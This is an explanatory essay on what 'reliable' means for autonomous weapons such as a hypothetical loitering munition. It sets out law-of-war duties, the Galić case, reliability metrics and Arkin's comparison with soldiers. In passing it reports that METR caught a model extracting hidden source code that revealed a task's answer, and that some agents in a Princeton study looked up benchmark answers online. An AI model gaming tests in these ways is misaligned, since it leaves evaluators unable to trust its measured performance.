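# What "reliable" means for an autonomous weapon, and whether reliability metrics can capture legal judgement

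## What an autonomous weapon does and what the law of war asks of its users

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person switches it on and usually sets where and for how long it will operate. But that person does not choose the particular vehicle, ship or human being it will strike, and generally cannot say in advance when it will strike, because both depend on what its sensors later detect. Governments, soldiers and scholars have argued about such weapons for well over a decade, and nearly all of them agree that an autonomous weapon must be reliable, but they disagree about what that means.

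The definition above follows that of the United States Department of Defense, which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat as the standard one: a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon counts even if an operator is watching and could override it, and it need not contain any artificial intelligence. According to Lundgren and Wood, the definition covers missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar transmitters) and even landmines. Some governments have used much narrower definitions. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve official definitions. The British one at the time covered only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and the French one covered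 only systems that, by France's own account, did not yet exist. Reliability is already a pressing question under the American definition, but it can wait under definitions like the British and French ones, which cover hardly anything in service. In 2026 a United Nations expert group settled on wording for lethal systems that largely follows the American text. The news outlet Anews reported after states met in Geneva in November 2026 that they had still not decided whether any new rules should be binding.

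According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), militaries currently use these weapons typically only against targets such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening, and cites loitering munitions as an example.

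### From activation to strike

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it dives onto a target. With many models, a person watches the video feed and picks the target. Suppose instead that a commander sends one to search an area of 100 square kilometres for two hours and strike mobile air-defence vehicles (trucks or tracked vehicles that carry radars and anti-aircraft missiles) without anyone approving the strike.

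Once the munition is over the area, its sensors measure the shape, heat, speed and radar emissions of whatever is below. Software called a classifier sorts each object into a category, here "air-defence vehicle" or "anything else", and often attaches a score to the result. The system then checks the result against the target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as marking a target. A profile might require a hull of a certain length, a rotating antenna and a score above 0.9. When an object matches the profile, the munition engages, meaning it steers onto the object and detonates. If nothing matches within two hours, the munition flies home or destroys itself, depending on the design.

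The profile contains only physical characteristics. "Military objective" is a legal category that no sensor measures, so whoever writes the profile is predicting that objects with those characteristics, in a given area on a given day, will be military objectives.

In simple weapons, engineers write the sorting rule by hand, for instance by tuning a missile to the frequencies of a certain radar. With machine learning, they instead collect labelled examples called training data, such as pictures of air-defence vehicles and pictures of lorries, buses, tanks and empty fields. An automatic procedure then adjusts the software until its answers match the labels. Software can fit its training data well and still fail on anything new, so the engineers keep some examples out of training, called test data, and run the finished classifier on them. A good test score is stronger evidence of how the classifier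 will perform in conditions that resemble the test data than in conditions that do not.

The classifier can make two kinds of error. A false alarm means treating something that is not a lawful target as a target, as when the munition dives on a crane lorry. A miss means failing to recognise a target, as when an air-defence vehicle drives past underneath and the munition flies on. If a test set contains 100 air-defence vehicles and 900 other objects, and the classifier flags 90 of the vehicles and 9 of the other objects, it has missed 10 per cent of the targets and raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of everything else. Engineers can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 will reduce false alarms, or at least not increase them, and will probably increase misses. A miss endangers the attacker's own pilots, while a false alarm may kill a lorry driver,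 so setting the threshold involves a choice about who carries the risk.

A test can also undercount false alarms, because its labels normally record what kind of vehicle is in the picture and not whether attacking it would be lawful. If a classifier flags an old missile launcher displayed outside a museum, the result is scored as correct, even though a strike on the launcher would be a false alarm in the legal sense.

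### The legal duties

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how force is used in armed conflict. The central treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Its rules apply to attacks by any means, so they cover attacks with autonomous weapons even though they don't mention them. People, rather than the weapons, have to comply with these rules.

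Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which requires the parties to "at all times distinguish" civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank or a military radar contributes by its nature, which rarely changes from hour to hour, whereas a hotel full of soldiers contributes by its use and stops doing so when the soldiers leave. The loitering munition is a comparatively easy case because air-defence vehicles, like tanks and radars, contribute by their nature. A weapon sent after requisitioned pickup trucks would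 be much harder to defend, because the trucks contribute only by their use.

Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether such an object is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not. The presumption for objects is narrower because it does not cover equipment of military design.

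Article 51(5)(b) sets out the rule of proportionality, which bans an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The law therefore accepts some civilian harm, but the article gives no number or formula for deciding how much.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching an attack if they expect the harm to be excessive. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, and where several targets would bring a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must call off or halt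 an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the harm would be excessive or that the target is not military. The ICRC takes "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances of the time, humanitarian and military. One party's declaration on the Protocol, reproduced by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), ties the word to the information and means available at the time, which seems to require more of a force with better sensors.

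Finally, Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers consider, among other things, whether the weapon can be directed at a specific military objective, because an attack with a weapon that cannot is indiscriminate under Article 51(4). The review takes place long before any particular attack and considers the normal or expected circumstances of use, so a weapon can pass and still be unlawful to launch in a particular case. According to the ICRC, a software change that affects how the weapon selects or engages targets calls for a new review.

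Not every military power has accepted the treaty. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, it had 175 ratifications as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Several of these six countries make loitering munitions. They are bound by customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow in practice and accept as law. These rules apply whether or not a state has joined a treaty. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), judges at the ICTY, the United Nations court for crimes in the Yugoslav wars, held that the ban on attacking civilians is customary and applies in all armed conflicts. They held the same for the ban on indiscriminate attacks, and counted disproportionate attacks as one type of these. The ICRC's position paper pairs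 the treaty's articles with rules from the ICRC's numbered study of customary law as follows.

| Duty | Additional Protocol I | Customary rule cited by the ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Articles 48 and 52(2) | 1, 7 and 8 |
| Doubt about a person | Article 50(1) | 6 |
| Doubt about an object | Article 52(3) | 10 |
| Proportionality | Article 51(5)(b) | 14 |
| Precautions | Article 57 | 15 to 21 |
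| Weapons review | Article 36 | none |

The match is looser in the two rows on doubt. There the ICRC refers to assessing whether the indications are sufficient to warrant an attack, but attributes the presumption of civilian status to the Protocol. The rule on doubt may therefore give more discretion to a state outside the treaty.

### The reasonable commander

"Excessive" and "feasible" are evaluative standards, so someone has to weigh considerations as well as find facts to apply them. Lawyers usually refer to a "reasonable commander", and the Galić judgment is a common source for the idea. Stanislav Galić led the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994, and the tribunal convicted him over its campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's people. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person"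 in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

A sincere forecast is therefore no defence if it was unreasonable. A bad outcome also does not prove a violation. According to the ICTY's summary of *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the rule depends on the harm "expected" and the advantage "anticipated", not on the damage actually done. The judges noted Germany's declaration, made when it ratified the Protocol, that a decision has to be judged on the information available at the time and without hindsight.

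On 1 June 1993 about 200 people, including children, were watching a football match in a car park in the Dobrinja district when two shells landed, killing more than 10 and injuring around 100. Many of the spectators were off-duty soldiers, as were about half of the victims. The majority of the judges found no evidence that the Bosnian Serb forces knew of the match, and treated the shelling as indiscriminate. They added that even if the gunners had known about the soldiers and aimed at them, an attack on such a crowd would clearly have been expected to cause excessive civilian harm. They gave no ratio or formula for judging this. Because the case was easy and this part of the reasoning hypothetical, it gives little help in deciding when harm is excessive if the military advantage is large and the crowd is small.

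The judges treated doubt in a similar way. Nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, on the information available, that the person is a combatant. In July 1993 a sniper killed Munira Zametica, a 48-year-old woman filling a bucket at a river, from about 1,100 metres. The judges reasoned that if the sniper had good optics, he could have seen that she looked like a civilian, and if he did not, he was reckless to disregard the possibility that she was one. Poor sensing therefore did not excuse him, and the same reasoning arguably applies to a commander who launches a munition knowing that its sensors cannot tell a launcher from a crane lorry. A reasonable person in that position would take into account what the commander knows about the weapon's error rates.

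### Before launch and after it

With an ordinary guided missile, the commander judges one target at one moment, whereas the loitering munition leaves the target, place and time open. The ICRC holds that every strike by such a weapon is an attack that begins at activation, and that the user must therefore be satisfied beforehand about any strike that could occur across the whole area and period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. It acknowledges that others define an attack differently. Under any definition, if nobody can intervene after launch, a human has to make the judgement before launch.

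The commander must ask what else within one hundred square kilometres, a square ten kilometres on each side, could match the profile: cranes, lorries with long loads, the launcher outside the museum, decoys put out by the enemy. The commander must also consider civilians. An air-defence vehicle might be alone in a field when the munition finds it, or under the windows of an apartment block, and the expected civilian harm differs enormously between the two. To weigh that harm against the military advantage, the commander needs some idea of what destroying one vehicle is worth. The ICRC accepts that where loitering weapons attack radars as part of a larger air operation, the user may assess the value of each strike in light of that operation. Without such a link between the strikes, each has to be justified separately.

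The duty of precautions requires the commander to consider alternatives, such as shrinking the area, shortening the flight, excluding the villages, waiting until there is less traffic, or using a weapon with a person watching the feed. In the ICRC's view, choosing an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse omitting a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. The commander also needs to know whether the weapon was tested in conditions like today's, with similar weather and the same kind of jamming.

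Circumstances can change while the munition is in the air. At 40 kilometres an hour a vehicle crosses the whole square in fifteen minutes, so an air-defence vehicle that was in open country at launch can be in a village long before the two hours are up. A column of refugees may come down the road. The air raid that the munition was supposed to protect may be called off, which removes much of the anticipated advantage. The crew may climb out and surrender, after which Article 41 protects them from attack, but a profile that describes only a vehicle contains nothing for recognising surrender.

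The commander's options depend on the link. If it works, an operator may see the refugees and abort. If the enemy jams it, or the design never included one, nothing "becomes apparent" to anyone who could cancel the attack, and the only protection is what the commander and the engineers built in beforehand. Better sensors and a better classifier would help with the crane lorry. It is less clear how they would help with the apartment block, where the munition may have identified the vehicle correctly and the question is whether the expected deaths are excessive. These cases raise the questions of what it would mean to call this weapon reliable and whether any measure of reliability would show that its use is lawful.

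## What "reliable" can mean

An aircraft engineer, a software tester, a machine-learning researcher and a defence ministry could disagree about whether the loitering munition that hunts air-defence vehicles is "reliable" without any of them being wrong, because they would be measuring different things. Most of their measures have formulas, so applying these to the same munition can show where the results differ.

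### Working for a stated time

In engineering, reliability is the chance that a system will carry out its intended function for a stated time, under stated conditions, without failing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give this as the classical definition. If breakdowns come at a constant average rate, the probability of getting through a mission of length t is

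R(t) = exp(−t / MTBF)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures. Suppose the munition's engine, airframe and electronics together break down once in every 200 flying hours on average. For a two-hour flight, R is exp(−0.01), or about 99 per cent, so if a force launches a hundred of these munitions, roughly one will break down in the air. An MTBF of 200 hours does not promise 200 hours of trouble-free flight. By the formula, only 37 per cent of munitions would last that long. The constant rate is also an assumption, and a doubtful one for a weapon that may have spent ten years in a depot.

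The 99 per cent figure does not measure whether the munition hits the right vehicle. If it flies for ninety minutes, dives onto a crane lorry and explodes on contact, every component has worked. The definition can also be read so that the intended function is to destroy air-defence vehicles, which makes hitting the lorry a failure, but the formula does not fit failures of this kind. It is based on operating time, which suits engine wear, while a classifier's mistakes depend on how many objects it has to classify. Two hours over an empty steppe give it far fewer chances to go wrong than ten minutes over a motorway.

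R(t) also counts all failures alike, which safety engineers usually don't do. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation certification sorts failures by severity, aiming for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours while tolerating minor ones more often. This sorting is stranger for a weapon, because some failures protect people. A munition whose fuse does not fire is a failure for its owner, but it may spare people standing next to the target vehicle (though it leaves an unexploded warhead behind).

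### The mix of demands

Software does not wear out. Given the same input and the same internal state, a program normally does the same thing again, so how often it fails depends on which inputs arrive. Software engineers therefore define reliability as failure-free operation over an operational profile, meaning the distribution of demands that the system will encounter. If one type of demand makes up a share p₁ of the total and the program fails on a fraction f₁ of it, and so on for the other types, then

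failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + ...

In the test set of 100 air-defence vehicles and 900 other objects, the classifier wrongly flagged 9 of the 900. Suppose that 90 of the other objects were cranes and lorries with long loads, and that these accounted for all nine false alarms. The classifier then fails on 10 per cent of these vehicles and on almost nothing else, and since they made up 10 per cent of the other objects, the overall false-alarm rate was 1 per cent. On a country road where they make up 2 per cent of what passes, the rate drops to 0.2 per cent. Beside a container port where they make up 40 per cent, it is 4 per cent. The same software's false-alarm rate differs by a factor of twenty between the two places, so a manufacturer's figure is of little use to a commander who does not know what mix of objects produced it.

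A bank can derive the operational profile of its payment software from last year's records. The munition's profile is much harder to specify because the enemy decides where to park the launchers, what to park beside them and how many decoys to put out.

The definition also depends on what counts as a failure. Rabanser and colleagues describe failure as a departure from correct service, which leaves open who decides what is correct. If an engineer carelessly draws up a target profile that fits a civilian weather-radar truck, the software has not failed by the standard of its specification when it matches the truck to that profile.

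### Accuracy on new examples

In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan review machine learning's own theory of reliability from a philosopher's point of view. In the standard theory, a model is reliable if it predicts accurately on new examples drawn from the same distribution as its training examples. If X is a picture, Y its correct label and f the classifier, accuracy is the probability that f(X) = Y for a new pair drawn from that distribution. Engineers can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it from test (held-out) data.

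The theory guarantees that, with enough test examples, there is only a small chance that the score will differ appreciably from the true accuracy. Grote and colleagues attach two conditions. The guarantee applies before anyone draws the sample, so an unlucky sample can still mislead. It also holds only if the engineers never use the test data to choose the model. A company that trains twenty classifiers, tests them all on the same data and sells the one with the highest score will quote an inflated score, because part of that classifier's lead is luck with those particular pictures.

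For simpler models, the theory can also be used to estimate how far to trust the score on the training data, provided the model's flexibility is limited. Moving one data point barely shifts a fitted straight line but can completely change the shape of a fifth-degree polynomial. Modern neural networks are so flexible that the theory gives no useful guarantee for them. Grote and colleagues point out that such a network will fit pure noise very well and then fail on new data. A buyer therefore has to rely on the held-out data and trust the seller not to have looked at it beforehand.

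The munition's classifier correctly labels 90 vehicles and 891 other objects in the 1,000-object test set, so its accuracy is 98.1 per cent. A classifier that never flags anything would score 90 per cent on the same set. Accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight, and it depends heavily on how many of each kind of object the testers included.

### Knowing when it is likely to be wrong

A commander might reasonably care as much about a classifier's confidence in an answer as about the answer itself. Calibration is how closely the confidence a system reports matches how often it is right. If a calibrated classifier gives each of 100 objects a 0.8 probability of being an air-defence vehicle, about 80 of them should be. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting cases into bins by confidence, finding the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that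 were right, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the result from 1, so that 1 means perfect calibration.

The weighting can hide the errors that matter for a weapon. With its threshold at 0.9, the munition would strike 99 of the 1,000 test objects, 90 of them correctly. Suppose its average confidence in those 99 was 0.99. It was right about 91 per cent of them, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08. If its confidence in the other 901 objects was perfectly calibrated, the average gap over the whole set is 0.008 and the calibration score is 0.992, which looks excellent. Yet one strike in eleven was wrong, when the software's confidence implied about one in a hundred. For a weapon that fires above a threshold, testers should at least report calibration separately for the cases above it.

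Well-calibrated scores can still be useless. Because a tenth of the test objects are air-defence vehicles, a program that gave every object a score of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not tell a launcher from a bus. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination. They pair each air-defence vehicle with every other type of object in the test and calculate the share of pairs in which the air-defence vehicle scores higher. A result of 1 means that the scores separate the two groups completely, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. A third measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome over all cases, so it penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. It can still mislead when targets are rare. The program that always answers 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.09, which becomes 0.91 out of 1 on the scale used by Rabanser and colleagues.

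If the scores do discriminate, the system can abstain when a score is low. A loitering munition can abstain by flying on, whereas a driverless car on a motorway has no obvious way to do so. Suppose that raising the threshold to 0.95 leaves 80 correct strikes and 4 wrong ones on the test set. Wrong strikes fall from 9.1 to 4.8 per cent of all strikes, but missed vehicles rise from 10 to 20 in a hundred.

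### Holding up when conditions change

Everything so far assumes that the munition meets the kind of objects and conditions it was tested on. Robustness is how well its performance holds up when they change. Freiesleben and Grote define it as the relative stability of some target, such as a model's accuracy, under specific interventions on something else, such as the weather. Nothing is robust in general, so somebody has to specify which changes count and how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. According to Grote and colleagues, which changes count depends on what one can reasonably expect in the setting, and the acceptable loss depends on how harmful errors are there.

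A simple measure of robustness divides accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones. If the munition's accuracy falls from 98.1 per cent in clear air to 88.3 per cent in fog, its robustness to fog is 0.90. A commander cannot infer from that figure how accurate the munition will be in snow or smoke, or against a launcher draped in netting. Grote and colleagues say that outside stylised conditions, robustness comes from trial and error, using new data, retraining and knowledge of the field, rather than from a theorem.

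Grote and colleagues also discuss a more demanding idea, that a model is reliable only if it reaches its answers in the right way. In a well-known example, a classifier told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. It could score well as long as the wolves were pictured in snow. A munition that had learned to recognise the concrete pads on which an army parks its launchers would have the same defect, and a test set full of concrete pads would not reveal it. Looking inside the model might reveal it, but neural networks are hard to inspect, and the tools for explaining them can be wrong or contradict each other. They also report a reasonable counterargument, that the inner workings may not matter much if the test data really do represent the conditions of use.

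Some philosophers hold a view called computational reliabilism, which says a user is justified in trusting a model that has a history of correct outputs, backed by formal checks, robustness tests, a record of successful use and the confidence of relevant experts. This works best where a doctor or judge weighs the output against other evidence before acting. Nobody can do that for the munition after launch. A new type of munition also has no history, and the force that uses it may never learn what it hit behind enemy lines.

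### Behaving the same way twice

AI agents are systems, mostly built on language models, that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a database. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure how reliable these agents are and found that the classical definition of reliability did not fit. That definition requires agreement on what counts as failure, but an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. It also requires a known distribution of demands, but an agent may encounter any website or instruction, and its operating conditions keep changing. All three difficulties apply to the munition to some degree, even if it does only one job.

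They therefore drew four dimensions of reliability, with twelve metrics in all, from the practices of aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability covers calibration and discrimination. Safety covers how often the system breaks a rule and how bad the results are.

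Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. If testers fly the munition five times over the same field with the same launcher in it and it attacks every time, it scores 1. With four attacks out of five it scores 0.36, and with three only 0.04. It also scores 1 if it never attacks, or if it strikes the same crane lorry on all five flights. The measure is meant to separate reliability from success, and a fault that recurs every time is easier to find and fix than one that comes and goes. But consistency alone is no reason to trust a weapon.

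Their safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where the worst violations have a severity of 1. They keep it out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. But the safety score can also hide them, since the munition would score 0.99 if it committed one violation of the worst kind in every hundred flights.

The team tested fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent did each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, deliberately made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

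The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracy from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent across its fifteen agents, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The two scales are not directly comparable, so the narrower range for reliability is suggestive at most. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 on discrimination, barely better than guessing, so its confidence did almost nothing to separate its good answers from its bad ones. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but some still had trouble when the same instruction was reworded.

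These results are about booking flights and looking things up, so they are not estimates of a weapon's reliability. The study also left out deliberate attacks, which is sensible for office software but a large omission for anything an enemy will try to fool. The main finding that applies to weapons is that a system can become more capable without becoming more dependable to the same extent.

The Princeton study also shows how easily such scores can be distorted. An early version had a mistake in its formula for outcome consistency, which gave zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree. The munition with four attacks out of five would have scored 0 instead of 0.36. The study also found that some agents had looked up the answers to GAIA online. On τ-bench, removing the tasks with wrong answer keys made almost all the agents look better calibrated, because an agent that is confident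 and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

### How often is often enough

A score also depends on the success rate the scorer has in mind. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports how long a task a model can handle, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this horizon at "a given level of reliability", and METR gives figures for 50 and 80 per cent. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. This means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two working days. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

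Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR gets such a figure by fitting a logistic curve that links a model's probability of success to the logarithm of the task's length. How far the horizon shrinks at a stricter success rate depends on how steep the curve is. If, for illustration, the odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long, a model with even odds at 16 hours has odds of four to one, or 80 per cent, at 4 hours. It reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes. A flatter curve could give the same 16-hour headline figure. If the odds halved only when the task got four times as long, the 80 per cent horizon would be one hour and the 99 per cent horizon about six seconds.

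Distance could play the same role for the munition. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of air-defence vehicles from 1 kilometre, and the odds of recognition halve each time the distance doubles. It then recognises 80 per cent from 2.25 kilometres and 50 per cent from 9 kilometres. The manufacturer could truthfully give its recognition range as 1 kilometre or 9, depending on the success rate it chose as the threshold.

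The horizon also depends on what the testers count as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected attempts to cheat more often than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same standard set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts. The equivalent for weapons is the old launcher outside the museum, which counts as a hit in a test based on vehicle types.

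### What defence ministries promise

Official policy uses "reliable" much less precisely. The United States Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, including that systems should be reliable. Under this principle, systems will have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department will test their safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout their life. NATO's 2021 principles follow the American text closely, but replace effectiveness with robustness and add a reference to certification procedures. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires systems to be "suitably reliable", to fulfil their intended design and deployment criteria, and to perform as expected within acceptable limits.

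The American and NATO principles mainly describe a procedure. If the maker of the munition defines its use as finding air-defence vehicles in open country and then tests it there, the maker has followed the principle as far as testing goes. The principles don't specify what result the test must show. They do rule out casually using the weapon outside its defined use, for example in a container port.

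The British text comes closer to requiring a result but does not define it. "Suitably" could mean suitable for the mission, for the civilians nearby or for the budget, and the principle does not specify who decides. "Intended" is also ambiguous. If the design criterion is to strike whatever matches the target profile, the munition meets it by striking the crane lorry. A commander intends to strike only enemy air-defence vehicles, and the law permits only some attacks on them. The British policy does, however, call for regular review of the acceptable limits, particularly when a system keeps learning or moves to a new setting.

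There is a fair defence of this vagueness. One set of principles has to cover payroll software, maintenance schedules and missiles, and no single failure rate would make sense for all of them. Officials can fill in the numbers for each programme. The trouble comes when a government cites the principle itself as evidence that its weapons are reliable, because until somebody has filled in the numbers it excludes very little. (The American directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, raises separate questions about its own wording.)

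### A number in a treaty

States have agreed once on numerical failure limits for a weapon that nobody aims at a particular person. They did so in the 1996 *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*, usually called Amended Protocol II, which is part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocol has been in force since December 1998, and the United Nations treaty register lists 106 parties.

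The limits apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and to those laid by hand outside marked and guarded areas. Manufacturers must design and build them so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that makes it inoperable when a component such as a battery runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days.

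For 10,000 mines, that allows up to 1,000 to remain after a month and up to 10 to remain dangerous after four months. If the self-destruction mechanism fails in the full 10 per cent of mines, the back-up can fail in only 1 per cent of those, because 1 per cent of 10 per cent is one in a thousand. A modest requirement on each mechanism therefore produces a much stricter one for the two combined, provided that they don't tend to fail together, as they might if damp got into both.

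A number was possible here because inspectors from two hostile countries would agree on whether a mine had destroyed itself within 30 days of being laid. The outcome depends mostly on the fuse and the battery, which the manufacturer controls, and hardly at all on who lives nearby or what the enemy does. Testers can lay a batch on a range, wait and count how many destroy themselves, without having to decide whether a passer-by is a soldier or a civilian.

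The same feature limits what the number achieves. A mine that kills a shepherd on day three and would have destroyed itself on day 30 meets the standard. The limits cover only how long the danger lasts. Other parts of the Protocol address whom it threatens, and they express the required judgement in words, with no figure for how much civilian harm is acceptable. Article 3 bans placing mines where the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" in relation to the military advantage, and requires all "feasible" precautions.

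States do not always set a numerical limit where they could. For scattered mines aimed at vehicles, Article 6 requires an "effective" self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up self-deactivation feature only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no failure rate for either. Failures are as easy to count for these mines as for anti-personnel mines, so states must have lacked agreement rather than a way of measuring. Even for anti-personnel mines, a state could put off meeting the limits for its existing stocks for up to nine years.

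A similar limit could work for one function of the loitering munition. If it finds no target in two hours, it is supposed to fly home or destroy itself, and a treaty could require that no more than one in a thousand remain live on the ground. A limit on wrong strikes would be much harder to write, because the rate changes with the mix of lorries on the road and somebody first has to decide which strikes were wrong.

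### One munition under every definition

The table below applies each definition to one imagined munition, using the figures from the examples above. It also assumes that one munition in 2,000 stays live on the ground after its flight. The pass marks are invented too, and stricter ones would turn several of the passes into failures.

| Definition | Result | Pass mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
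| Engineering: two hours without a breakdown | 99% | At least 98% | Pass |
| Software: false alarms on a country road | 0.2% | At most 2% | Pass |
| Software: false alarms beside a container port | 4% | At most 2% | Fail |
| Machine learning: accuracy on held-out data | 98.1% | At least 95% | Pass |
| Calibration over all test objects | 0.992 | At least 0.95 | Pass |
| Calibration over the objects it would strike | 0.92 | At least 0.95 | Fail |
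| Abstaining below 0.95: wrong strikes as a share of all strikes | 4.8% | At most 5% | Pass, with 20% of targets missed |
| Robustness to fog | 0.90 | At least 0.95 | Fail |
| Agent measures: same outcome on five identical flights | 0.36 | At least 0.80 | Fail |
| Agent measures: safety, with one grave violation per 100 flights | 0.99 | At least 0.95 | Pass |
| Recognising vehicles from 3 km, lenient success rate | 75% | At least 50% | Pass |
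| Recognising vehicles from 3 km, stricter success rate | 75% | At least 80% | Fail |
| US principle of 2020 | Tested within its written use | Testing within a defined use | Pass |
| UK principle of 2022 | Depends on the reader | "Suitably reliable" | No verdict possible |
| Mine-style limit: still live after the flight | 1 in 2,000 | At most 1 in 1,000 | Pass |

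## The view that measured performance is the right test

The same munition can pass or fail depending on how reliability is defined, so someone has to choose a measure. One view is that an autonomous weapon is reliable enough if it attacks the wrong people and objects less often than soldiers would in its place. A lorry driver whose crane is mistaken for a missile launcher dies whether a person or a classifier makes the mistake. On this view, if the classifier makes that mistake half as often, refusing to use it leads to more deaths.

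A standard based on measured performance doesn't require perfection, which no army has achieved. It also makes the dispute partly empirical, because people who disagree about machines in general could still agree on a count of wrong strikes.

### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for this view in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He was convinced that robots could behave better in battle than soldiers, though he did not expect them to behave perfectly.

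Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching car carries a bomb may shoot because waiting could be fatal, whereas a robot can wait and risk destruction. Engineers can also leave out the fear and anger that push soldiers towards crimes. Arkin expected robots to have better sensors than human eyes and ears, and to combine information from many sources faster than a person can. He thought robots working alongside soldiers might also report crimes by either side, and might deter some just by being present.

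He also hoped that robots would avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Eurasia Review's *Lethal Autonomous Systems And The Future Of Warfare*, however, lists the same disaster among the mistakes of automated air defences, because the ship carried the Aegis system. When a crew and a machine both contribute to an error, anyone comparing their performance has to decide which of them to attribute it to.

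Arkin relied on a US Army mental health survey from the Iraq war for evidence of how soldiers behave. According to *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007), Army medical experts surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between 28 August and 3 October 2006. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should count as insurgents. The table gives some other answers. The torture figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and the rest from Arkin.

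| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

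Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. This finding supports Arkin's argument more than any other in the survey because it links misconduct to anger, which machines lack.

The rest gives less support than it seems to. "Mistreating" meant needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone, so the 10 per cent is not a rate of unlawful killing. Most of the other questions concerned attitudes. HuffPost reported that officials chose the units with the most exposure to combat, so the figures are probably worse than those for the whole force. None of the answers shows how often troops mistook a civilian for a fighter, which is the number needed to compare them with a classifier.

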